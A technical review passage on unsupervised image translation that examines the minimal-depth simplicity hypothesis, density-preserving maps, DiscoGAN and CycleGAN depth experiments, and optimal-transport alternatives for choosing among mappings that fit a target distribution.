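Restricting attention to minimal networks doesn't solve the problem for ReLU either. Grillo and Montúfar constructed a region of weights where no unit is superfluous but the function still doesn't determine the weights. In *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026) constructed networks in which every pair of consecutive layers has identifiable weights but the whole network does not. A proof therefore can't be built up from short pieces alone, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to extend the one-hidden-layer proof by Galanti and colleagues one layer at a time.

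None of these theorems settles whether the assumption holds for Leaky ReLU. The hidden symmetries that Grigsby and colleagues describe arise when units output zero or when a layer maps its input into fewer dimensions, and neither happens in an invertible Leaky ReLU network. So the assumption could well be true for almost all weights. The alignment-tracking count above doesn't depend on it, and the number of density-preserving maps is the more serious problem for the hypothesis.

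### Rotations and twists

Suppose that $D_A$ is a standard Gaussian, the bell curve's counterpart in $M$ dimensions. It looks the same from every direction, so every rotation $Q$ preserves it. Take any minimal mapping $h$ and rotate its input first:

$$h\circ Q=W_{k+1}\circ\sigma\circ\cdots\circ\sigma\circ(W_1Q).$$

The rotation can be multiplied into the first matrix, so the new mapping has as many layers as the old one and fits equally well. In two or more dimensions, there are therefore infinitely many minimal mappings. Reducing the depth doesn't narrow them down, because they all need the same number of layers.

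These alternatives can be badly wrong. If $D_B$ is the same Gaussian and the intended mapping leaves everything where it is, the risk of a rotation is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|Qx-x\|^2=2M-2\,\mathrm{tr}\,Q ,$$

where the trace $\mathrm{tr}\,Q$ is the sum of the diagonal entries. Over all rotations the trace averages zero, so a random rotation has an expected risk of $2M$. A constant function that always outputs the centre has a risk of $M$.

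The theorem still holds here, but it doesn't help. Counted as functions, the rotations are infinitely many density-preserving maps of depth zero, so the upper limit is infinite. Under the similarity relation of Galanti and colleagues, the rotations fall into a single group, because rotating a Gaussian input doesn't change the distribution of activations in any layer. $h$ and all its rotated versions then count as one mapping in the theorem.

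Other density-preserving maps are not linear. Spread points uniformly over a disc of radius 1 and turn each one around the centre by an angle that depends on its distance $r$ from the centre:

$$P(r,\theta)=(r,\;\theta+2\pi r).$$

Each thin ring of points only rotates, so the distribution stays uniform. The centre doesn't move, the rim makes a full turn and ends where it began, and a point halfway out lands on the opposite side. Measured against the map that leaves every point in place, this twist has a risk of $1-3/\pi^2$, or about 0.70, which is worse than the 0.50 from always guessing the centre. Any other rule for how the angle depends on $r$ would also preserve the distribution, so the disc has enormously many twists.

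Depth may help rule out twists. The first matrix can't absorb a twist, and a Leaky ReLU network is piecewise linear, so it can only approximate the curved motion. Approximating a tight twist accurately should take many layers. A gentle twist may need only a few, but it also causes less misalignment. If natural images had only twists and no rotations, preferring shallow networks would be a reasonable way to avoid the worst misalignments.

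Galanti and colleagues expect density-preserving maps to be rare in natural domains. They argue that near-perfect symmetries are uncommon and that the ones that exist, such as the mirror image of a car, are easy to understand. Swapping individual images with equally likely ones would require a discontinuous function, which only a very deep network can approximate. Swapping larger groups of images would work only if the distribution were almost uniform within each group.

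This argument leaves out symmetries that can't be seen in the pixels. Suppose an invertible network $f$ generates the images from Gaussian noise. Applying a rotation $Q$ to the noise behind each image, as Moriakov and colleagues did in their proof, gives the density-preserving map $f\circ Q\circ f^{-1}$. If $f$ has $m$ layers, this map has at most $2m$ for any rotation. So all of these maps fall within the theorem's limit of $2k$ layers if generating the images from noise takes no more layers than translating them. Generation probably takes more layers in most cases, because turning a man's face into a woman's starts with a face, and generating one from noise has to do much more. But the number of maps within the limit then depends on how hard translation is compared with generation, which can't be determined by counting visible symmetries.

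### The search for density-preserving maps

To test the prediction that such maps are rare, Galanti and colleagues trained DiscoGAN to map a set of images to itself. The identity would be a perfect solution, so they added a term to the loss,

$$-\sum_{x\in A}|x-h(x)| ,$$

which rewards the network for moving images away from themselves. A network that moved them far and still had a low discrepancy would have found a density-preserving map. They repeated this at different depths on male faces, female faces, handbags, shoes and two sets of edge drawings. In each cell below, the first number is the distance from the identity and the second is the discrepancy.

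| Images | 4 layers | 6 layers | 12 layers | 14 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male faces | 0.09 / 0.37 | 0.42 / 0.60 | 0.45 / 0.17 | 0.45 / 0.10 |
| Female faces | 0.06 / 0.32 | 0.36 / 0.40 | 0.44 / 0.11 | 0.45 / 0.11 |
| Shoes | 0.06 / 0.15 | 0.15 / 0.28 | 0.30 / 0.10 | 0.30 / 0.10 |
| Edges of shoes | 0.23 / 0.17 | 0.50 / 0.21 | 0.49 / 0.45 | 0.43 / 0.45 |

Galanti and colleagues concluded that they could not find a density-preserving map. The shallowest networks learned the identity despite the reward for avoiding it. Somewhat deeper networks learned the identity but changed the background colour. Still deeper networks learned other mappings, which the researchers dismissed for failing the round trip.

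The reported discrepancies don't support so firm a conclusion. At 14 layers, the map for male faces was as far from the identity as at any depth, and its discrepancy was 0.10. In the same paper, Galanti and colleagues treated a discrepancy of 0.091 as a good fit for an eight-layer network that turned male faces into female ones. The six-layer network, which they preferred for its alignment, had a discrepancy of 0.203. By that standard, the deep networks for faces and shoes found density-preserving maps. They also found them at the relevant depth, because if six layers is the minimal depth for translating faces, the theorem covers maps with up to twelve layers.

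A search for rivals to the intended mapping ought to count functions that match the distribution but fail the round trip. The paper defines a density-preserving map by its discrepancy alone. The theorem does cover only invertible functions, and a failed round trip suggests that the network sends several faces to the same output, but it could also mean that the return network trained badly. The hypothesis also predicts that a small network needs no round-trip penalty. Without that penalty, a function that merges some images and still matches the distribution is a valid rival.

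If a network turns light backgrounds dark and dark ones light, and both are equally common, it has learned a density-preserving map other than the identity. This is fairly harmless if we only care about the face.

Some of the results favour the prediction. With six layers, the networks for faces moved the images far only when the fit was very poor, and on edges of shoes the deep networks never got the discrepancy below 0.45. The four-layer results are harder to interpret. The male faces barely moved, but a discrepancy of 0.37 means that the network couldn't even copy them well, although the identity needs no layers in the theory. It would probably have failed at any other density-preserving map too. Each discrepancy also comes from a discriminator trained for that run, and a weak discriminator makes a bad fit look good. The experiment gives some evidence that shallow density-preserving maps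 of faces are hard to find, but little evidence that maps of twice the minimal depth are rare.

### Counting exact solutions

Moriakov and colleagues counted the exact solutions of the CycleGAN problem without limiting depth. An automorphism is an invertible map that preserves density. Every automorphism turns an exact solution into an exact solution, and exactly one automorphism links any two, so the automorphisms act "freely and transitively" on the solutions. If an exact solution exists, there are therefore exactly as many as the domain has automorphisms. This result needs no assumption about weights and is an equality, whereas Galanti and colleagues give an upper limit. The minimal mappings are a subset of these solutions, but the equality doesn't show how large that subset is.

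Their digit experiment shows that networks do learn such maps. CycleGAN tended to turn 2s into 6s and back. A separate classifier labelled the inputs and outputs, and the two sets of labels tended to follow a fixed permutation. They would have been unrelated if the network had ignored its input. Moriakov and colleagues suggest that the network may separate which digit an image shows from the style of the handwriting. It could then permute the ten digits and keep the style, and any permutation would work if the digits are about equally common.

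This counts against the claim that density-preserving maps are hard to find. The network was trained with the round-trip penalty and without any reward for avoiding the identity, yet it learned a different map. However, Moriakov and colleagues didn't vary the depth, so a shallower network might have learned the identity. They suspect that the architecture strongly affects how often such permutations appear.

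One way to discourage them is an identity loss, a penalty with weight $\alpha$ on the distance between each image and its translation. It makes automorphisms that move images a long way more expensive, but only up to a point. For a pair of networks $h$ and $h'$ and a smooth automorphism $P$, Moriakov and colleagues proved that

$$\mathcal{L}(h\circ P,\;P^{-1}\circ h')\le\max(c,1)\,\mathcal{L}(h,h')+2\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\,\|P(x)-x\| ,$$

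where $\mathcal{L}$ is the full loss including the penalty and $c$ is the most by which $P^{-1}$ stretches distances. A small $\alpha$ therefore leaves many rearranged solutions nearly as good as the original. Between very different domains, such as MR and CT scans, $\alpha$ has to be small, because a large penalty would stop the network from translating at all.

They tried this on brain scans, translating between two types of MR image called T1 and FLAIR. They guessed that flipping an image left to right roughly preserves the distribution, and compared the trained networks' outputs with flipped copies of those outputs. Without an identity loss, flipping raised the total loss only from 0.83 to 1.01. But it cut the accuracy of T1-to-FLAIR translation from 23.8 to 15.4 decibels, or about seven times the squared error. With $\alpha=10$, flipping raised the loss from 0.46 to 2.31, a large enough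 gap to distinguish the two. The accuracy of the unflipped translation hardly changed, at 24.6 decibels, and was no higher at $\alpha=40$.

In Galanti and colleagues' theory, a flip has depth zero, just like the rotation of a Gaussian. The flipped translation therefore has the same complexity as the correct one, and no limit on $C(f)$ can exclude one without excluding the other. If a real network avoids the flip, it does so because of its convolutions, not because of the minimal depth in the theorem.

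## What happened when researchers varied the number of layers?

The simplicity hypothesis predicts that a working translation system will eventually start to pair things up wrongly as layers are added. Whatever the theorem covers, this can be tested on ordinary convolutional networks. Galanti and colleagues did so with DiscoGAN in 2017, and in 2021 they published a larger set of results with and without the round trip.

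### Faces at six depths

The main experiment used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with labels for attributes such as hair colour. The labels were used to split the photographs into three pairs of domains: men and women, blond and black hair, and faces with and without eyeglasses. Translating each pair in both directions gives six tasks.

DiscoGAN's translation network has an encoder, which condenses the 64-by-64 image, and a decoder, which builds a new image from the result. The two mirror each other, so layers come in pairs. Kim and colleagues had used eight layers for faces. Galanti and colleagues used their public code to try every even number of layers from 4 to 14.

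Nobody has a photograph of the same man as a woman, so even the experimenters couldn't calculate the risk. They measured how much the output resembles the input instead:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_A}\big[\cos\big(f(x),\,f(h(x))\big)\big].$$

Here $f(x)$ is the list of numbers that a deep layer of VGG, an image-recognition network, produces for the image $x$. The cosine is 1 when two such lists point in the same direction and 0 when they have nothing in common. In 2017 the researchers used a version of VGG trained to recognise faces, so a high score suggests that the translated face still looks like the same person. (The 2021 paper describes a general-purpose VGG, but several of its values are identical to the old ones.)

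A network that returned every photograph unchanged would have a perfect similarity of 1, so the similarity is informative only alongside the discrepancy. Each cell below gives the similarity, then the discrepancy, for networks trained with the round trip.

| Task | 4 layers | 6 layers | 8 layers | 10 layers | 12 layers | 14 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male to female | 0.301 / 0.521 | 0.269 / 0.203 | 0.103 / 0.091 | 0.106 / 0.094 | 0.096 / 0.080 | 0.110 / 0.084 |
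| Female to male | 0.313 / 0.872 | 0.287 / 0.122 | 0.118 / 0.155 | 0.109 / 0.075 | 0.095 / 0.074 | 0.104 / 0.091 |
| Blond to black hair | 0.395 / 0.447 | 0.293 / 0.204 | 0.260 / 0.092 | 0.136 / 0.082 | 0.101 / 0.084 | 0.097 / 0.081 |
| Black to blond hair | 0.347 / 0.663 | 0.285 / 0.264 | 0.245 / 0.071 | 0.113 / 0.068 | 0.093 / 0.074 | 0.097 / 0.082 |
| Removing eyeglasses | 0.493 / 0.311 | 0.402 / 0.144 | 0.377 / 0.065 | 0.173 / 0.062 | 0.153 / 0.058 | 0.148 / 0.051 |
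| Adding eyeglasses | 0.481 / 0.542 | 0.382 / 0.528 | 0.377 / 0.226 | 0.131 / 0.243 | 0.138 / 0.097 | 0.137 / 0.085 |

The similarity drops sharply at a certain depth, which varies by task. For hair and eyeglasses it declines slowly up to eight layers, drops by half or more at ten, and changes little after that. For the two gender tasks the drop comes between six and eight layers, although the eight-layer values are in doubt because another table in the 2017 paper has much higher ones. Most of the improvement in discrepancy comes before the similarity drops. From eight layers to ten, for example, the hair networks' similarity falls by about half while their fit barely improves.

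The researchers' own judgment of the male-to-female images agrees with this. With four layers, the network failed to produce women. Six layers gave the best alignment and eight gave better images, but with more than eight the output no longer corresponded to the input. The researchers suggest that Kim and colleagues prioritized image quality over alignment when choosing eight layers.

We can apply the recommended procedure to these numbers by adding layers until the discrepancy falls below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.25, it works in all six tasks, stopping at six layers in four and eight in the other two, each time before the similarity drops. With a threshold of 0.2, which Galanti and colleagues used for other experiments in 2018, it rejects the six-layer network for the male-to-female task by 0.003 and moves on to eight layers, where the similarity is 0.103. It also adds too many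 layers in the task of adding eyeglasses. With a threshold of 0.1, it adds too many in three of the six tasks. So a lenient threshold works well, as they advised, but someone without the similarity scores would have no obvious reason to choose 0.25 over 0.2.

The individual cells are hard to interpret. Galanti and colleagues describe them as the best values from a wide search over the learning rate, the weight on the round trip and the number of filters per layer, which ranged from 10 to 300. They don't report which settings produced these values, so two neighbouring columns may differ in width as well as depth. It is also unclear whether the two numbers in a cell come from the same network. The paper gives no score for pairs of unrelated faces, so it is hard to know whether 0.1 means that no resemblance to the person remains.

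A third measure in the 2017 paper complicates these results. Galanti and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the face descriptors to distinguish, for example, men from women, then tested it on images before and after translation. For male to female, it was right 93% or 94% of the time at every depth, even at four layers, where the discrepancy was above 0.5 and the researchers considered the images a failure. Either the test was easy to pass or the shallow network did better than it appeared to. For adding eyeglasses, accuracy rose from 77% at eight layers to 85% at ten, just where the similarity collapsed. The eight-layer network kept the face but was worse at adding the glasses.

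The researchers had rejected weight size as a measure of complexity, and choosing the mapping with the smallest weights would not have led to the six- or eight-layer mappings they favoured. Those mappings never had the smallest weights, and on some measures they had the largest. Among the five 18-layer copies of the learned mappings, the copy of the eight-layer mapping had the largest weights in both directions between male and female, whether the researchers added up absolute values or squares. Before copying, the average norm per layer based on squares was highest at six layers, again in both directions.

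### Training without the round trip

The first prediction was that a small enough network needs only the adversarial loss. Galanti and colleagues reran all 36 combinations of task and depth without the round-trip terms, and the results hardly changed. Here are the similarities for one task of each kind.

| Task | Round trip | 4 layers | 6 layers | 8 layers | 10 layers | 12 layers | 14 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
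| Male to female | with | 0.301 | 0.269 | 0.103 | 0.106 | 0.096 | 0.110 |
| | without | 0.332 | 0.292 | 0.110 | 0.115 | 0.132 | 0.117 |
| Blond to black hair | with | 0.395 | 0.293 | 0.260 | 0.136 | 0.101 | 0.097 |
| | without | 0.415 | 0.313 | 0.254 | 0.113 | 0.121 | 0.109 |
| Removing eyeglasses | with | 0.493 | 0.402 | 0.377 | 0.173 | 0.153 | 0.148 |
| | without | 0.531 | 0.433 | 0.353 | 0.151 | 0.122 | 0.141 |

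Removing the round trip changed the similarity by at most 0.064 on any of the six tasks, and the similarity dropped at the same depth with or without it. The discrepancies were also close, except for a value of 0.82 for male to female at 14 layers, which is almost certainly a misprint for 0.082. So on faces, the shallow networks didn't need the round trip, and including it didn't fix the deep ones. This fits the earlier argument that a return network can learn to undo a wrong alignment.

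The comparison has one weakness. The search allowed weights on the round trip as low as 0.00001, and a network trained with a weight that low is practically the same as one trained without the round trip. If the winning settings had low weights, the two sets of results would agree simply because the networks were trained in nearly the same way.

Results on images other than faces were mixed. Using only the adversarial loss and the published architecture for each dataset, Galanti and colleagues got good translations in both directions between shoes and drawings of their edges, but nothing meaningful between handbags and shoes. The full DiscoGAN, which includes the round trip, can turn a handbag into a shoe of a similar style, one of the best-known examples in the field, so the round trip seems to have contributed something here. A smaller network might have managed without it, but they didn't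 try this task at other depths. They also noticed that the adversarial loss succeeds alone in a few of the pictures in the paper on DualGAN, a similar system, exceptions that nobody had remarked on.

The best evidence on the round trip comes from experiments with CycleGAN on two datasets where the correct outputs are known but withheld from the learner. One pairs aerial photographs with maps, and the other pairs photographs of building façades with diagrams that label features such as windows and doors. Galanti and colleagues could therefore compare each output with the true image instead of with the input. They trained the system 20 times in each condition and averaged the scores. LPIPS, the second measure in the table, uses the activations of a trained network to measure the distance between images, so lower is better.

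| Training | Maps: similarity | Maps: LPIPS | Façades: similarity | Façades: LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full CycleGAN | 0.601 | 0.213 | 0.319 | 0.561 |
| Without the round trip | 0.585 | 0.235 | 0.363 | 0.530 |
| Without the adversarial loss | 0.391 | 0.542 | 0.275 | 0.696 |
| Input left unchanged | 0.358 | 0.711 | 0.242 | 0.725 |

On maps, the adversarial loss alone achieved about 93% of the full system's gain in similarity over an unchanged photograph. On façades, it beat the full system on both measures. The round-trip loss alone was barely better than leaving the input unchanged, which makes sense because a network can make a perfect round trip by copying its input.

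This is good evidence that the round trip is often unnecessary, but weaker evidence about why. The networks had six blocks of layers for maps and four for façades, each block with a skip connection around it. The researchers didn't vary the number of blocks in this comparison, so the table doesn't show whether the networks' small size is why the adversarial loss was enough.

They also cite two earlier tests by other groups as partial confirmation. In the first, UNIT, another system for unpaired translation, reportedly lost only a little accuracy on maps without its round trip. In the second, Zhu and colleagues' test on street scenes, they call the results without the round trip "slightly worse", which understates the problem because the network gave every photograph the same labels.

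### Other systems, in pictures only

In 2017, Galanti and colleagues put off experiments with CycleGAN. Its discriminator judges an image patch by patch, and they worried that this would constrain the output locally and hide the extra freedom from more layers. Looking for an effect of depth in CycleGAN would therefore be a tougher test of the prediction. *On Unsupervised Image-to-image translation and GAN stability* (2024) makes a related point, attributing the likeness between CycleGAN's inputs and outputs to the local nature of convolution.

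Galanti and colleagues reported such an effect in 2021. When they used CycleGAN to turn aerial photographs into maps, it did best with four or six layers and lost the alignment with more. They also varied the depth of a CycleGAN that turned label diagrams into photographs and of a Wasserstein GAN that removed eyeglasses from images. The Wasserstein GAN's loss is a discrepancy of the kind defined at the start.

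The results of all three experiments are shown only as sample images. That is understandable for eyeglasses, where there is no true answer to compare with, but true maps exist, and the same researchers used them to score CycleGAN in the comparison above. They could also have measured the error against the true map at each depth. This would have been much better evidence than similarity to the input, because a network can score well on similarity by leaving the photograph unchanged. A few sample images can show that some outputs went wrong, but not how often, or whether another training run at the same depth would have gone wrong too.

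### Teaching a deep network with a shallow one

If shallow networks get the alignment right and deep ones make better images, it would be nice to have both. Galanti and colleagues proposed a method in two steps. First train a shallow network $g$ as usual. Then train a deeper network $h$ to minimise

$$\mathrm{disc}(h\circ D_A,D_B)+\lambda\,R[h,g],$$

where $\lambda$ sets how strongly $h$ has to imitate $g$. The first term asks for convincing images, and the second keeps each output near the one that the shallow network gives for the same input. In the 2018 paper, Galanti and colleagues call this inverted knowledge distillation, because distillation normally uses a large network to train a small one.

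They gave $g$ six layers in every task and trained it with the full DiscoGAN method. The deeper network had no return network, since its alignment was supposed to come from $g$. At ten layers, the guided networks kept much more of the original face:

| Task, at ten layers | Similarity, unguided | Similarity, guided | Discrepancy, unguided | Discrepancy, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male to female | 0.106 | 0.204 | 0.094 | 0.109 |
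| Female to male | 0.105 | 0.215 | 0.075 | 0.082 |
| Blond to black hair | 0.106 | 0.197 | 0.097 | 0.225 |
| Black to blond hair | 0.106 | 0.179 | 0.094 | 0.165 |
| Adding eyeglasses | 0.105 | 0.272 | 0.263 | 0.370 |

The rise in similarity is unsurprising, because the outputs of $g$ resemble their inputs, and so will the outputs of a network that imitates $g$. The discrepancies are more informative, and show that guidance made the fit clearly worse for hair and eyeglasses. It made the fit only slightly worse for the gender tasks, and no worse for female to male at twelve layers, where the guided network had a similarity of 0.214 and a discrepancy of 0.073, compared with 0.093 and 0.076 without guidance.

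A twelve-layer network can represent a translation that fits the target distribution just as well as the one ordinary training found, and keeps much more of the face. Minimizing the discrepancy therefore does not favor the better translation. This is some of the most direct evidence for the ambiguity that the hypothesis is meant to explain.

The method got harder to apply as the networks got deeper. With eight layers, the guided network for male to female had a similarity of 0.316, compared with 0.267 for the network it was imitating. With ten and twelve layers, the guided network's similarity fell to about 0.2, and its distance from $g$ grew from 0.054 to 0.077. The researchers wondered whether better optimisation would fix this.

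They also describe how the extra layers improved the images. When the six-layer network turned a man into a woman, it left traces of a beard, which deeper networks removed. In one photograph of a blond person with a red object behind their head, the six-layer network turned both the hair and the object black. An eight-layer guided network could distinguish the hair from the object, and deeper ones produced realistic black hair. Extra layers also produced sharper images of shoes and handbags from their edges. The method doesn't appear in the 2021 paper.

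### Two values for the same network

The doubt about the eight-layer networks comes from a difference between two tables in the 2017 paper. The table on depth lists a similarity of 0.103 for male to female and 0.110 for female to male. In the table on guided training, which includes ordinary networks for comparison, the values are 0.280 and 0.260. Galanti and colleagues don't mention the difference.

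A misprint seems unlikely, because the discrepancies also differ between the two tables (0.091 and 0.077 for male to female, 0.150 and 0.107 for female to male). The results look like they came from separate training runs. The tables agree at eight layers for the hair and eyeglasses tasks, and at ten and twelve layers for the gender tasks. At six layers the similarities nearly match, but the discrepancy for female to male is 0.122 in one table and 0.310 in the other.

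If the higher values are right, the similarity drops between eight and ten layers in all six tasks. That pattern would be tidier, but it would fit a little awkwardly with a hypothesis that ties the right depth to the difficulty of the task. It would also contradict the same paper's claim that no depth gives both a very low discrepancy and a good alignment. An eight-layer network would have an alignment of 0.280 and a discrepancy of 0.077, so Kim and colleagues would have chosen well without any trade-off.

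If the lower values are right, the guided eight-layer network for male to female tripled the similarity, from 0.103 to 0.316. With the higher value, similarity rose only from 0.280 to 0.316. The 2021 paper doesn't settle which value is right. In it, Galanti and colleagues kept the 0.103 and presented it as the best result of an extensive search, although the other run in their earlier paper did better on both similarity and discrepancy.

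If both values are real, two runs of the same network can differ by as much as the whole drop, so one number per depth isn't enough to show exactly where the drop occurs. It is much safer to say that it occurs somewhere between six and ten layers. Counting the runs with and without the round trip, the 2021 paper reports 24 similarities for networks of four or six layers, all at least 0.269, and 36 for networks of ten or more layers, all at most 0.195.

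## Is depth what selects the solution?

DiscoGAN's translation networks kept much less of the original face once they had more than about eight layers. According to the simplicity hypothesis, this happens because a deeper network can represent more alignments. But adding layers to this kind of network also changes other things, some of which could also make it keep less of the face.

### A score that rewards copying

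In all six tasks, the similarity between input and output was highest at four layers, where the discrepancy was worst. We would expect both from a network that barely changes the photograph. Some of the decline in similarity between four and eight layers may therefore only mean that the networks had started to perform the task. Copying can't explain the further drop between eight and ten layers for the hair networks, though, because their fit hardly changed.

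A better test would use domains where copying the input scores badly and the experimenter knows the correct output for each input. Shrestha and colleagues have a suitable task, with edge drawings of shoes in one domain and photographs of shoes rotated by 90 degrees in the other, so an output that lines up with its input is wrong. Rerunning the depth experiment on this task and scoring each output against the true photograph would show whether deep networks stop matching each drawing to the right shoe or only stop producing outputs that resemble their inputs.

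### The narrowest layer

A programming guide from Packt describes how DiscoGAN's encoder reduces the image's height and width from layer to layer. Adding layers may therefore also shrink the network's narrowest point, which limits how much information about the face can pass through.

If every extra encoder layer halves the height and width, a 64-by-64 image shrinks to 8 by 8 in a six-layer network, 4 by 4 with eight layers, 2 by 2 with ten and a single position with twelve. A single position can't be halved, so at least one encoder layer in the fourteen-layer network must have kept the size the same. With 300 filters per layer, the most that Galanti and colleagues tried in 2021, the narrowest layer would hold 4,800 numbers at eight layers and 1,200 at ten, compared with 12,288 in the image.

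A network that has to compress a face into so few numbers can still produce convincing faces, since GANs routinely generate them from about a hundred random numbers. But it may lose the details that make the person recognisable. That would produce the low discrepancy and low similarity seen in the deep networks, and it would involve no ambiguity.

The guided networks of Galanti and colleagues are evidence that this is not the whole explanation. The twelve-layer network for turning male faces into female ones kept much more of the face than ordinary training did, so much of that information could pass through the network. However, it kept less than the eight-layer network, and a narrower layer could explain that.

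The control is to add layers that don't change the height or width, so the narrowest layer stays the same size, and separately to shrink the narrowest layer at a fixed depth. An easier check is to train each architecture to reproduce its own input and see how much of the face descriptor survives. That task has only one right answer, so ambiguity can't be the cause if part of the descriptor is lost.

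### Harder training

Plain deep networks are hard to train, which is one reason people add skip connections. The deep networks' discrepancy was among the lowest, which suggests that training didn't simply fail. But training can go wrong in a way that the discrepancy doesn't reveal. A plain network with random initial weights mixes its input at every layer. A deep one may therefore start with outputs that have little to do with their inputs, and nothing in the adversarial loss would restore the connection.

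One way to test this is to train the same deep networks on matched pairs. If a twelve-layer network learns the right alignment from pairs, then training can reach it, and the lack of pairs must explain why unpaired training fails. Guided training comes close to this test because the shallow network supplies a target for every image. The deeper networks matched these targets less accurately, which suggests that training difficulty plays some part. But the discriminator was also training them to produce sharper images, so the test isn't clean.

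Another control is to keep the depth fixed and change only the scale of the random initial weights. *Optimal Unsupervised Domain Translation* (De Bézenac, Ayed and Gallinari, 2019) does this with CycleGAN on a small artificial problem where the true pairs are known. The network recovered the right pairing when the scale was 0.01 but not when it was 1. Over five runs at each setting, larger initial weights increased both the average error and its variation between runs.

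The architecture was the same throughout, so the network could represent the same functions every time. Depth therefore can't be the only thing that determines the alignment, though it may also matter.

### Moving each example as little as possible

De Bézenac and colleagues think CycleGAN prefers mappings that change their inputs as little as possible. Its network contains residual blocks, each of which adds a correction $v_k$ to whatever it receives:

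$$x_{k+1}=x_k+v_k(x_k).$$

If the initial weights are small, each block's correction is close to zero, so a stack of these blocks starts out close to the identity however many there are. Training then moves the examples until they match the target distribution, and little pushes them further. This could explain how CycleGAN's usual six-block network gets good alignments even though it has 18 convolutional layers, more than any network in the DiscoGAN depth experiment. These blocks probably don't preserve the alignment at every depth, since the 2021 sample images suggest that CycleGAN also loses it when the network is deep enough.

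The mathematical version of this idea is optimal transport. Choose a cost $c(x,b)$ for turning $x$ into $b$. Among all the mappings that match the target distribution, find the one with the lowest average cost:

$$\min_h\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_A}\,c\big(x,h(x)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad h\circ D_A=D_B .$$

A standard theorem guarantees exactly one such mapping if both distributions have densities and the cost is a strictly convex function of the difference $x-b$, such as the squared distance. The mapping is invertible, and its inverse is the minimum-cost mapping in the opposite direction, so mapping a point there and back recovers the original without a separate penalty.

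Optimal transport picks a single solution on the line segment, where depth left two. Every mapping that fits raises the points from height 0.5 to height 2, which adds $1.5^2=2.25$ to the squared distance. If the mapping sends horizontal position $x$ to $u(x)$, the total cost is

$$2.25+\mathbb{E}\,(x-u(x))^2=2.25+\tfrac16-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(x,u(x)),$$

because $x$ and $u(x)$ are both uniform and each has variance $1/12$. The covariance is largest, at $1/12$, when $u(x)=x$, and the cost is then 2.25. For $u(x)=1-x$ the covariance is $-1/12$ and the cost is about 2.58. No other mapping that fits costs more, so the mirror image comes last, behind every way of cutting up the segment and shuffling the pieces. (A segment has no density in the plane, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply, but the calculation doesn't need it.)

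Transport cost also separates the rotations of a Gaussian, which all have depth zero. Only the identity costs nothing.

The similarity score in the depth experiment was effectively a transport cost with its sign reversed, measured on face descriptors, because the squared distance between two lists of numbers scaled to length 1 is $2-2\cos$, where $\cos$ is their cosine similarity. The experiment therefore found that deep, plain networks move faces further. The simplicity hypothesis predicts this, but we would also expect it if shallow networks and networks with skip connections start closer to the identity.

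The theorem shows that an optimal mapping exists, but it doesn't show that CycleGAN finds it. The direct evidence that it does comes from very small problems. In one, de Bézenac and colleagues trained five residual blocks to turn one bell curve into another with a different mean and variance. When the initial weights were small, the distributions after each block followed the optimal path fairly closely, but when the initial weights were large, they followed no clear path and the pairing was lost.

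Some evidence also counts against a reliable preference for small changes. Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Guiding the One-to-one Mapping in CycleGAN via Optimal Transport*, found that CycleGAN sometimes learns a seemingly random choice among the mappings that fit, and proposed extra constraints to control which one it learns. In Moriakov and colleagues' experiment, CycleGAN permuted the digits even though leaving every image unchanged would have incurred no penalty.

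To separate the two explanations, we could train plain and residual networks over the same range of depths, each with small and large initial weights, while keeping the width of the narrowest layer fixed. If depth causes the loss of alignment, both kinds of network should lose it as we add layers, whatever their initial weights. If the starting point is responsible instead, residual networks with small initial weights should stay aligned at every depth.

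### When the smallest change is the wrong one

Least movement is a bad criterion whenever the intended mapping moves points a long way. If that mapping sends each point on the segment to its mirror image, optimal transport gives the wrong answer.

De Bézenac and colleagues built an example from handwritten digits. In one domain, 0s are on the left of the image and 1s are on the right. In the other, the positions are swapped. A network can get from one domain to the other either by changing each digit in place or by moving it to the other side. Both solutions fit perfectly, and the data are the same whichever one the user wants. CycleGAN changed the digit in 99.9% of test images and never moved it. Changing the digit alters the image less, since moving it means erasing it and redrawing it on the other side.

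To get the other solution, the researchers changed the cost function. They trained a classifier to distinguish left from right, found which features of the encoded images it relied on, and left those features out of the distance. Moving a digit sideways then added almost nothing to the cost. With this change, their own method moved the digit correctly in 83.4% of the images and changed the digit in another 15.4%. But the researchers had to know to ignore position, and the classifier needed position labels.

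One criticism of the simplicity hypothesis is that counting layers takes no account of what a task is meant to preserve. This is fair, but it applies equally to any fixed distance. When photographs of shoes are matched to drawings of their edges, minimising the squared distance between pixels may pair dark shoes with dense drawings, whatever their shapes. Single-cell measurements of gene activity and DNA accessibility have no obvious distance between them. With optimal transport, the user still has to decide which differences count as small, instead of which mapping is simplest.

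Matching the distribution exactly can also force mistakes. Suppose that 60% of the photographs show boots but only 40% of the drawings do. A mapping that matches the proportions has to turn a third of the boots into sandals. Gazdieva, Korotin and colleagues (2023), in *Extremal Domain Translation with Neural Optimal Transport*, loosen the requirement to

$$h\circ D_A\le w\,D_B ,$$

which lets the mapping produce any kind of output up to $w$ times as often as it occurs in the target domain. With $w=1$ this is ordinary optimal transport. With $w=1.5$, every boot can stay a boot. As $w$ grows, the lowest possible cost never rises, and it approaches the cost of extremal transport, which sends each input to its nearest neighbour anywhere in the target domain.

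On the segment, the nearest neighbour of $(x,0.5)$ is $(x,2)$, so the answer is the same for every $w$. In general, many inputs can share a nearest neighbour, and the outputs may then be less varied than real examples. The method still depends on the chosen distance. Its main advantage is that, unlike the simplicity hypothesis, it doesn't assume that the intended mapping reproduces the target distribution exactly.

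### Matching several groups at once

Instead of choosing among the mappings that fit, we can collect information that makes fewer of them fit. In 2024, Shrestha and Fu proved that labels can leave only one. Each example has a label $u$ that translation shouldn't change, such as a face's gender when the task is to turn photographs into cartoons. One mapping then has to match the distributions for every label separately:

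$$h\circ D_{A\mid u}=D_{B\mid u}\quad\text{for every label } u .$$

The theorem assumes that the intended mapping is smooth and invertible, and that the groups are "sufficiently diverse". Groups are sufficiently diverse if, for any two separate connected regions of domain $A$, at least one group is more likely to fall in one than in the other.

To see why this is enough, suppose that $h$ matches every group but differs from $y$. Then $P=y^{-1}\circ h$ moves some example, and because $P$ is continuous, it carries a small region around that example to a separate region. $P$ also preserves the distribution of every group, so the two regions are equally likely in every group, which the diversity condition rules out.

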